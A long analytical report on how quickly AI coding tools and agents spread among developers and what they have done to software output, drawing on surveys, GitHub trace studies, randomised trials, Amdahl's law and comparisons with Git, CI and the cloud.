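Coding agents work in a loop. A language model selects an action, such as reading a file or running the tests, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) dates the early products to 2024 and the more established ones to spring 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that May.

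### What the surveys found

Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools in 2023. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used them that year, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (78.5% before rounding). With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of use are −0.24, 0.49 and 1.30. They rose by an average of 0.77 per year, which implies 5.7 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, compared with 4.8 years for Git at the rate of its fastest phase. A ceiling of 90% would shorten the estimate for AI to 4.5 years, but a logistic curve through the 2023 and 2025 figures would then pass through 65% in 2024. With a ceiling of 100%, it passes through 63%, which is closer to the survey's 62%.

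The same line predicts 89% for 2026, but the survey found 83%, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Growth may have slowed, but the question also changed. Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools "in your development process", while in 2026 it asked people to tick the kinds they used at work, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Someone who used AI only for a hobby project could have said yes in 2025 but not in 2026.

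The mix of people answering the survey may also have changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, down from more than 49,000 a year earlier. Developers who take their questions to an AI tool have less reason to visit Stack Overflow, where they would see the survey. If this made AI users half as likely to answer as non-users, the true share of developers using AI in 2026 would be about 91%.

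Other surveys differ on both the level of use and the speed of adoption. SlashData found that use of AI-assisted tools rose from 61% to 79% in the two years to early 2026, which implies that adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* found higher use, with 90% of professional developers regularly using some AI tool at work in January 2026 and 74% using one made for developers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports that by May to July, 90% used coding agents at least weekly and 68% daily.

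Stack Overflow's figures for agents are far lower. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes an April survey of 1,100 people, of whom 59% used agents at work at any frequency and 37% used them daily. JetBrains counted only people with programming jobs, set quotas for each region and reweighted the answers, while Stack Overflow's respondents included students and academic researchers. People may also disagree about what counts as an agent. JetBrains's figures are hard to reconcile with each other, since a rise from 74% to 90% in five months would imply a 10-to-90 time of only 1.6 years. Some of that rise probably comes from comparing two different surveys.

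Agents seem to be spreading faster than AI tools in general did. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using agents rose from 31% to 59% in about 11 months, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take three and a half years. But the 59% comes from an April survey that was small and specifically about agents. If agent users were twice as likely as others to answer it, the true share was 42%, and going from 10% to 90% would take about eight and a half years.

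### Traces in GitHub projects

Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, such as an instruction file with a recognisable name, a commit that lists the agent as co-author, or a pull request from a branch named after the agent. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. By February 2026 they had found them in 22% of the projects.

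They also made a higher estimate, because developers can switch off many of these traces. Among projects with agent files, only 61% also had a commit showing an agent's involvement. If the search missed the same proportion of users among projects without agent files, the true total was about 29%.

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of a coding agent's commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods and found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code by late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them.

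By April 2026 the range for the original projects had risen to 26–33%. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 72–76% among 12,794 projects started after August 2025. Git may also have spread faster in new projects.

However, the figure for new projects probably overstates the difference. A project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months to be included, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects were also about AI agents, so their developers were unusually likely to use them. In both groups, a project counts as an adopter even if only one contributor tried an agent once.

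### AI tools beside the older ones

The table combines these estimates with those for earlier tools. It includes CASE as an example of a tool that reached many organisations without becoming part of their everyday work.

| Tool | Release | Lead time | 10-to-90 time | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | 1957 | Under 5 months | No reliable estimate | Sites with an IBM 704 |
| CASE tools | 1980s | Under 12 years | No estimate | Leading organisations |
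| Git | 2005 | 5–6 years | 6–11 years | Developers in opt-in surveys |
| Cloud services | 2006 | About 3 years | 29.5 years | EU enterprises |
| Online CI services | 2011 | Under 5 years | No reliable estimate | Popular GitHub projects |
| Containers | 2013 | Under 7 years | No reliable estimate | Backend developers |
| VS Code | 2015 | About 1 year | 4.4 years | Stack Overflow respondents |
| AI coding tools | 2021 | Under 2 years | 5.7 years (SlashData: 10) | Stack Overflow respondents |
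| Coding agents | 2024 | Under 18 months | 3.5 years, very uncertain | Stack Overflow respondents |
| Coding agents | 2024 | About 2 years or less | No reliable estimate | Established GitHub projects |

The lead time for AI tools is only an upper limit, because Stack Overflow didn't ask about them before 2023. An earlier version of Our World in Data's chart showed 0% use in 2020, since mainstream AI coding assistants arrived in 2021. Extending the 2023–2025 trend line backwards would put the 10% mark in late 2020, before Copilot existed, so adoption must have grown faster at first than later, perhaps because ChatGPT brought in many developers at once.

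This also makes 5.7 years a doubtful estimate of the rise from 10% to 90%. AI tools passed 10% between mid-2021 and the survey of May 2023. If they pass 90% in 2027 or 2028 on Stack Overflow's count, the rise will have taken between four and seven years.

AI tools differ from Git more in lead time than in the time taken to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Git's lead time was at least two and a half times as long, while the 10-to-90 time for AI tools, 5.7 years, is only about a tenth shorter than the 6.4 years implied by Git's first and last Eclipse surveys. But the difference in lead time almost disappears with other starting dates. Git passed 10% only two to three years after GitHub opened and made it easier to use. Tabnine, an earlier completion tool, was already using a language model in 2019, and counting from then gives AI tools a lead time of two to four years.

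AI tools were not unusually fast compared with VS Code. Compared with the cloud, AI's advantage is mostly in the 10-to-90 time.

### Scoring a forecast from 2021

In mid-2021, just after Copilot's preview, a forecaster could have predicted what share of developers would use AI tools five years later by looking at how far older tools had spread five years after release. Three of the older tools have usable figures for that point. Git had reached about 7% of developers in the Eclipse survey, online CI services 40% of popular GitHub projects, and VS Code about 64% of Stack Overflow's respondents, judging by its fitted curve. The median of the three figures is 40%.

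Stack Overflow's 2026 figure was 83%, so the forecast would have been less than half the actual share. Even a forecast based on the most successful of the three tools would have been 19 points too low. Correcting for survivorship bias would have made the forecast worse.

The forecaster could also have used the same record to estimate a probability. One of the three tools had passed 50% after five years, which would give AI tools a 33% chance of doing so. Adding three failed tools would lower that to 17%. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened, so lower scores are better. Because AI tools did pass 50%, these forecasts score 0.44 and 0.69, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single outcome can't show that the method is bad, since events with a 33% chance happen a third of the time, but this one doesn't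 support relying on the median.

A forecaster who noticed that Copilot was an editor add-on might have relied mainly on the history of VS Code, which individuals could also adopt without consulting their team. The resulting forecast of 64% would still have been too low, but by much less.

The older tools' adoption histories would have been far more useful for forecasting in 2023. Starting from that year's 44% and applying Git's average growth rate of 0.68 gives 76% for 2025 and 86% for 2026, both within three points of Stack Overflow's figures. Developers' stated plans were less accurate. In Stack Overflow (2023), 44% of professionals used AI tools and another 26% planned to start soon, for a total of 70%. Two years later, the share of all respondents using them was nine points higher than that total, so some people probably started without having planned to.

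Git's history therefore helped to predict how quickly AI tools would spread once many developers were using them, but the record was little help in predicting when they would reach that point. Anyone forecasting adoption from a tool's first release should allow for a lead time of a few months to six years, and for the chance that the tool never reaches 10% adoption.

### Turnover among products

The smooth rise in AI use hides large changes in which products developers use. JetBrains's surveys give these shares of professional developers using each product at work:

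| Product | Mid-2025 | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Claude Code | About 3% | 18% | 39% |
| Cursor | Not given | 18% | 12% |
| Codex | Not given | 3% | 16% |

Claude Code's share of developers went from about 3% to 39% in roughly a year. VS Code took two years to go from 7% to 35%, and Git took three to go from 2% to 28%. Few developers seem to have adopted Claude Code as their first AI tool, since 90% were already using some AI tool in January, when Claude Code's share was 18%.

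A forecaster who followed only Copilot would have seen it stall at 29% and might have concluded that adoption of AI tools was near its limit. Mercurial's supporters made the opposite mistake, since they were right about the category but wrong about the product. Forecasts of how many developers will use AI tools should be based on the whole category, and a forecast for any one product needs a much wider range.

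The size of Copilot's decline is less certain. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists Claude Code and Copilot as the most popular agents, at 66% and 59%, a much smaller lead for Claude Code than in JetBrains's survey. Many people use both. Robbes and colleagues found traces of more than one agent in a third of the GitHub projects that had adopted any.

### Why they spread quickly

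A developer can start using an AI tool alone, often within minutes, whereas colleagues who shared a repository had to switch to Git together. AI tools also work inside software that developers already have. Copilot works in VS Code and in JetBrains's programming environments, where 39% of its users run it, and several rival agents work in those environments too. This makes AI tools easy to try and equally easy to replace, which helps explain the turnover.

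Most of these tools run their models on the provider's servers, so developers don't need powerful computers and the provider can give every user a better model on the same day. Adoption in the GitHub projects slowed between September and December 2025, then picked up sharply in early 2026. Robbes and colleagues link the pickup to the more capable models released at the end of 2025. An earlier version of their study noted a possible slowdown, and a curve fitted then could have put the ceiling on adoption too low.

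Developers also learn about tools from each other. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) cites a 2011 paper by Murphy-Hill and Murphy in which developers rated watching their peers as one of the best ways to discover tools. According to the 2011 paper's title, this happens infrequently. Google posted a weekly newsletter about tools in its restrooms, and researchers found that it got developers to try them.

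The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such influence can build up in a 1978 model, which Henley summarises. Each person adopts once a certain share of the group has done so, and that share is the person's threshold. If r(t) is the share who have adopted by round t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Suppose a company has 100 developers. One will try a new tool unprompted, another needs to see one colleague use it, a third needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first developer's choice persuades the second, the two of them persuade the third, and so on until everyone adopts. Now suppose the second developer needs to see two colleagues use it instead of one. The first developer adopts and nobody follows, although the two groups are almost identical. If real developers behave at all like this, small differences at the start could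 make lead times very hard to predict.

Engineers may be more likely to try AI coding tools when their colleagues use them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers had 54% higher odds of trying Copilot's command-line agent if at least a quarter of the colleagues they exchanged code reviews with had recently used it. This could also be because similar people work together.

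Employers can also push adoption. In Stack Overflow's April survey, half of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers and 28% of academic researchers. Copilot's share in January was 40% at companies with more than 5,000 employees and 29% overall, which suggests that company purchases matter. Employers can also end a product's use. Microsoft, for example, announced that it would withdraw most of its engineers' Claude Code licences.

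People learning to code give a rough idea of how AI tools spread without pressure from employers. In 2023, 55% of learners used the tools, a larger share than among professionals, but this rose only to 63% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. That implies a 10-to-90 time of almost 11 years, nearly twice as long as for all respondents. Employer pressure could explain the difference, but so could teachers who discourage AI or learners who want to practise without it. None of these surveys can show how much employers, colleagues or the convenience of the tools sped up adoption.

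### Having, using and delegating

Most developers who use AI tools use them every day. In 2025, 47% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI tools daily, which is 60% of those who used them. In 2026, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily, and 31% of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day with AI. This looks very different from CASE, which many buyers hardly used. However, the comparison is incomplete because these surveys cover the tools people use and don't count licences that companies buy and nobody uses.

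Handing whole tasks to AI is much less common. In the April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% stopped agents from making system changes without approval. If the 63% refers only to people who use agents, then at most about 22% of all respondents let an agent work alone more than rarely. About two-thirds of respondents to the 2026 survey used AI to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Nearly half trusted its output when they could easily check it, while 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

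Use also varies widely across repositories. Among GitHub projects with visible agent commits, agents helped with about 10% of commits in the median older project and close to 30% in the median newer one. Both figures are probably too low, because developers can hide an agent's involvement or make the commit themselves. Even an accurate count would not measure delegation, because a developer may have approved every step the agent took.

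Forecasters therefore need a separate adoption curve for each kind of use. The share of developers who use any AI tool has little room to grow, but the share who regularly delegate whole tasks could still rise several-fold. Stack Overflow's 83% is a poor guide to how much programming AI does without close supervision.

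## What AI coding tools have done to software output

AI coding tools have greatly increased the amount of code developers produce, but the amount of finished software has grown much less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that adopting every generation of AI tool raised their commits by 180% and their releases by 30%. Results from other studies range from a 19% slowdown to a more than twofold speedup. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies cover different tools, developers and measures of output.

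### Early trials of Copilot

The best-known early result comes from a laboratory experiment in spring 2022, when Copilot could only complete code as a developer typed. *Dear Diary*, by Butler, Suh and colleagues, describes how 95 professional programmers tried to write a small web server, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast. The task was new, self-contained and almost all coding, which is unusual for a developer's working day.

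Butler and colleagues ran a randomised trial on ordinary work at a large software company. Engineers who had never used Copilot either got it for three weeks or agreed to go without. Copilot made no statistically significant difference to how much code they changed, how many pull requests they created or how long they spent programming. Its users did come to like AI tools more and find them more useful. Only 64 engineers in the two groups finished the trial and kept to its rules, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain. Many of those with Copilot also coded less than they had hoped because of planning, support duty or holidays.

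Larger trials did find gains. Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that AI assistance raised completed tasks by 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no speedup. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

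### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the other parts as slow as before. The same arithmetic applies to a job:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of working time that the tool affects, measured before adoption, and s is the task speedup on that share. If coding is 30% of the job and becomes three times as fast, it takes 10% of the job's original time. The other work still takes 70%, so the whole job takes 80% as long, an overall speedup of 1.25. Even if coding were instant, the overall speedup would be only 1.43. A tool that made 90% of the job ten times as fast would cut the total to 19% of the original time, a speedup of about 5.3.

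Earlier studies that Butler and colleagues cite found that developers spend roughly 11% to 21% of their time coding. If they coded 2.3 times as fast, their output would rise by 7% to 13%. Accenture's figures fall in this range, so the laboratory result and the much smaller workplace gains can both be right. A gain of 26% is harder to explain by faster coding alone, because even instant coding would raise output by at most 27%. Copilot may have helped with other work, such as looking things up, or the developers in those trials may have spent more of their time coding.

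Each new tool also raises output by less if it speeds up the same part of the job as earlier tools. After the first tripling in the example, coding takes up an eighth of the remaining work. A second tool that tripled coding speed again would raise output by just 9%.

The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, but someone has to check what an AI tool writes. Suppose coding shrinks from 30% to 10% of the original time, as above, but reviewing code grows from 10% to 20%. The whole job then takes 90% as long, and output rises by 11% instead of 25%.

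### METR's trials

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a summary of the trial.

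These developers knew their projects very well, so they had little to learn about the code from an AI tool. The tools were also weaker than later ones. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* could not remember whether they had used agents at the start, and found that models had since become much more capable. The slowdown is good evidence of how the tools of early 2025 affected expert developers, but a poor guide to how agents affect anyone in late 2026.

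METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial gave an unreliable signal. Among the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

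Many developers in METR's trial no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If AI halved the time for 30 of every 100 equally long tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 15% overall. But if developers held back half of those 30, the trial would find a saving of only about 9%. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work. Some developers struggled to record their time because they did other things while an agent was running.

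A November 2026 pilot, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot used a single task whose result a computer could measure, which probably suits AI well. Because everyone had AI, it also doesn't estimate how much either model helped compared with working without AI.

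### Coding agents at Microsoft

Randomised trials are becoming harder to run, so much of the evidence about agents comes from observing people who chose to use them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, between January and April 2026.

The engineers who tried Copilot CLI were not a random sample, and their colleagues' use of it was the strongest predictor of who tried it. The odds of trying it were 82% higher for engineers whose manager had recently used it, and more than three times as high where over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying with the tool if they used it on at least five of their first 14 days. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests per week before the rollout had 31% higher odds of staying than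 those who had created none. People who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative.

Engineers who kept using the tools had often been busier to begin with, so comparing users' output with non-users' would exaggerate the tools' effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead used the pull requests of engineers who never adopted either agent to predict how many pull requests adopters would have merged without one. They estimated the relationship between the two groups from 15 months of earlier data. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, so the method didn't produce a gain where there should have been none.

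The gain lasted all four months. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. In an earlier study by He and colleagues, open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor lost their gains in commits and lines of code within three months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the contrast. Another possible explanation is that they followed individual engineers, while the Cursor study averaged across whole projects, where less keen users gradually joined the first enthusiasts.

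Engineers also merged more in weeks when they used the agents more, rising from 15% more with three days of use to 50% more with at least five. These figures are weaker evidence, because an engineer with many easy changes to make may use an agent every day and would have merged more that week anyway.

The 24% applies to engineers who were already merging code regularly and who used an agent in the first full week of January, so later or less active users may gain less. But all of them already had access to Copilot in their editors, so the figure measures what command-line agents added to older AI tools, and the total effect of AI could be larger. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

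### What pull requests leave out

Pull requests vary in size and value. If the average one became about 19% smaller, merging 24% more of them would add no code. Agents can also make it worthwhile to fix small problems that developers would otherwise have ignored, and each fix adds as much to the count as an important feature. Employers can also make the count less reliable. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that companies such as Meta and Uber track staff's AI use in performance reviews, which gives engineers a reason to run agents whether or not the result is useful.

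Counts can also miss benefits, including work that developers could not have done before. A developer who becomes able to build a phone app, for example, may merge no more pull requests than before. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers who adopted Claude Code. The average developer had been using 0.9 programming languages a month, and this rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded commits that named Claude as co-author.

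Quispe and Xu do not claim that Claude Code caused the whole change. A developer may install an agent because they have already decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language. If many people adopted the tool to start a particular project, we would expect the spike in the first month.

### From code to releases

Researchers can reduce the problem of deciding what to count by following work through to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with other, similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

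| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The rise in pull requests is far larger than at Microsoft, but it reflects every generation of AI tool, not just the latest. The data also come mainly from public projects, and less active developers, who had more room to grow, gained most. Because the comparison is between people in different years, other changes on GitHub could have affected the result. But it is hard to think of another change that would multiply code 17-fold while barely changing releases, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single number.

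More software releases do not necessarily lead to more use. Since mid-2025 the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for free software. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of the four platforms. A growing share never attracted even a modest number of users. Either many of the additional applications are poor, or people need more time to discover them.

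To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, such as reviewing code. If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The value of θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a stage depends on the material it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so the two are poor substitutes and ρ is −3. Suppose θ is 0.5 and AI triples the amount of code. Output then rises by 24% at the next stage and by 10% at the stage after that. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

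This model is stricter than Amdahl's law, which assumes developers can spend the time they save on the rest of the job. In practice, they can spend some of that time reviewing, so the model may overstate how much human effort limits output. The estimate of 0.25 also depends on the model being right. Gains would shrink in the same way if developers used AI mostly for experiments they never meant to release.

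Company data show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted later or not at all. Assistants that suggest code had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become larger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer.

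That result is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. If coding is 30% of the job and becomes 30% faster, Amdahl's law gives an output gain of about 7%, which the data cannot rule out. Chen and Stratton also date adoption for each firm rather than each person, so their estimates average people who used agents with colleagues who did not.

### Review queues and rework

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

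A modest rise in pull requests can cause long delays if reviewers are already busy. In a simple queue model, where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to approval is one divided by the spare review capacity. A team that can review ten changes a day and receives eight has spare capacity for two, so approval takes half a day on average. If submissions rise by 24%, to 9.92 a day, the average climbs to 12.5 days. Real reviewers would react long before delays reached that level, either by working longer, which uses up some of the time that AI saved, or by checking less carefully, which lets more faults reach users.

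Data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, suggest that both problems have grown. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros's figures for 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail division had a jump in outages caused by AI agents and now requires senior engineers, whose time is probably scarcest, to approve AI-assisted changes by junior ones.

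Agents may also make code harder to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar projects that had not. Monthly commits rose by 36% in 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, but by only 3% in 117 projects that had already used AI in their editors. Code complexity, an indicator of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Automatic checks also found about 18% more potential faults, though the rise was not statistically significant for projects with earlier AI tools.

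The 3% figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −14% to +23%. Microsoft's engineers gained 24% even though they already had AI in their editors, so having earlier tools doesn't always eliminate the benefit of new ones. The finding on complexity is worrying because a team that merges more changes this month may spend next year untangling them, and none of these studies lasted long enough to subtract that work from the gain. However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that code quality in the two sets of projects sometimes differed even before adoption.

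### What developers report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover the newest tools, but they measure what people believe. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed on their own recent work by almost 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. People can do a task much faster without gaining much if they would not otherwise have done it. Suppose a chart would take a researcher ten hours by hand, takes one hour with AI, and is worth two hours of other work. Using AI saves nine hours on the chart, but the researcher gains only the equivalent of one hour.

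Estimates based on records of AI use have the same weakness. METR (2026) used a language model to judge how long seven of its staff would have needed, without AI, for the tasks they gave to Claude Code, and warned that the result probably overstates the gain. The records leave out everything people do without AI. Staff also tend to work on what they know best, so they would have needed less time than the average engineer. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for OpenAI's Codex project, because people might never have written some of that code by hand.

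Even respondents' estimates of value may be too high. METR checked the public work of two people who had reported some of the largest gains and concluded that both had overstated them. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

The 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also found that most individuals felt more productive. *Vibe Coding* reports that Faros data published alongside the DORA report showed that review times rose steeply. These findings can be compatible because the person who writes a change faster is often not the person who reviews it.

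Reported time savings have not always risen as the tools improved. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed much less friction than before AI. An influx of less skilled users can't explain the drop. Most developers were already using AI in 2025, and the number of users would have had to grow 2.6-fold to cause a drop this large, even if none of the newcomers saved ten hours.

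Respondents to METR's survey recalled the opposite trend. They said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Developers may find it harder to imagine working without AI as they get used to it. Some may also have started counting the time they spend correcting its output. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending even more of their time on such corrections than developers did. Neither survey is good evidence of whether actual savings rose or fell.

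### Beside continuous integration and the cloud

The gains from AI look enormous or ordinary depending on which figures a forecaster compares. Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 6.9% rise in sales at large US firms that adopted the cloud would be unfair, because a firm can write far more code without selling more. The table pairs results that measure more similar things.

| Tool | Change | Compared with |
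|---|---|---|
| CI | 20.5% more merged pull requests from a project's core developers | The same projects before adoption |
| Command-line agents | 24% more merged pull requests per engineer | A prediction based on non-users |
| CI | 59% more releases per project | The same projects before adoption |
| All AI coding tools | 30% more releases per developer | Similar developers a year earlier |
| Cloud computing | 6.9% higher sales | Firms that had not adopted |
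| Coding agents | No significant rise in completed tasks, and at most 12% | Firms that adopted later or not at all |

The closest comparison is in pull requests, where the two gains are about the same size. But the CI figure has no control group and covers whole projects, so some of its gain may come from more people joining. Microsoft's figure covers individual engineers and leaves out the benefit of their earlier AI tools. AI has therefore probably raised pull requests more than CI did, though the studies can't show by how much.

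The figure for releases is larger for CI than for AI, but the CI figure also lacks a control group, so the evidence for AI is better. The comparison with the cloud is even looser because it sets completed tasks against sales. Completed tasks are closer to sales than commits are, but a firm can complete more tasks without earning more, or use the cloud to sell more without writing any software.

FORTRAN's fourfold saving should be compared with the early laboratory experiment with Copilot, since both concern savings in writing a program. By that measure, the first Copilot had a smaller effect than FORTRAN, the first successful compiler. FORTRAN also saved a larger share of the whole job's cost, because programming had been at least half of it.

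The studies also cover different lengths of time. Firms took about four years to learn to use rented servers efficiently, while Murphy-Hill and colleagues observed engineers for four months. Gains from today's agents could grow as teams reorganise their reviews and testing, or shrink as hard-to-maintain code starts to slow them down. Chen and Stratton's range of roughly zero to 12% is a reasonable starting point for forecasting AI's effect on a typical firm's finished work in the first year. The effect is likely to be higher for keen individual users.

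## Whether AI coding tools belong in this reference class

As with earlier developer tools, firms that adopt AI coding tools need people to review changes, answer for failures, connect the tool to existing systems and learn to use it well. But AI can do a growing range of work, unlike a compiler, which does one job. The record of earlier tools is therefore a better guide to AI's effect over the next year or two than over the next ten years.

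### What firms still have to do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term allows for large effects. They expect AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change, which can take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a capability, such as a language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. During diffusion, individuals start using the product and later change what they do to suit it. A better model is only an invention, and Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and useful products.

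Several findings about AI coding tools fit this account. Chen and Stratton blamed code review for the missing output at firms that adopted agents. Companies are responsible for their software no matter who wrote it, and Amazon's retail division now makes senior engineers approve some AI-assisted changes. Firms also need time to learn how to use new tools. They took about four years to learn to use rented servers efficiently, and the first coding agents came out only in 2024.

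*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is compatible with both views. If AI raises a firm's output by 5% this year, the gain could level off at 20% or keep growing as agents take over more of the job. Forecasters could learn more from firms that have used AI for years. If output at those firms still jumps whenever a much better model comes out, AI differs from Git, which never gave its long-time users repeated jumps in output.

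### Work that moves to AI after adoption

The share of a developer's job that AI can speed up has grown even for early adopters. GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code in 2021, and developers can now hand it whole tasks. FORTRAN didn't expand in this way, since later versions still translated formulas, as the 1957 version had.

By Amdahl's law, AI that works ten times as fast as a person raises output by 37% if it does 30% of the job, by 117% if it does 60%, and by 426% if it does 90%. A forecaster who measured the 37% gain and treated it as permanent would forecast far too little growth in output if AI's share of the job kept growing.

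Earlier tools also grew in range, as when cloud providers began with storage and computing power and later added many other services. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI's range is growing, and the best-known measure of that comes from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes rather than how long the model works. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a logistic curve to its results and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

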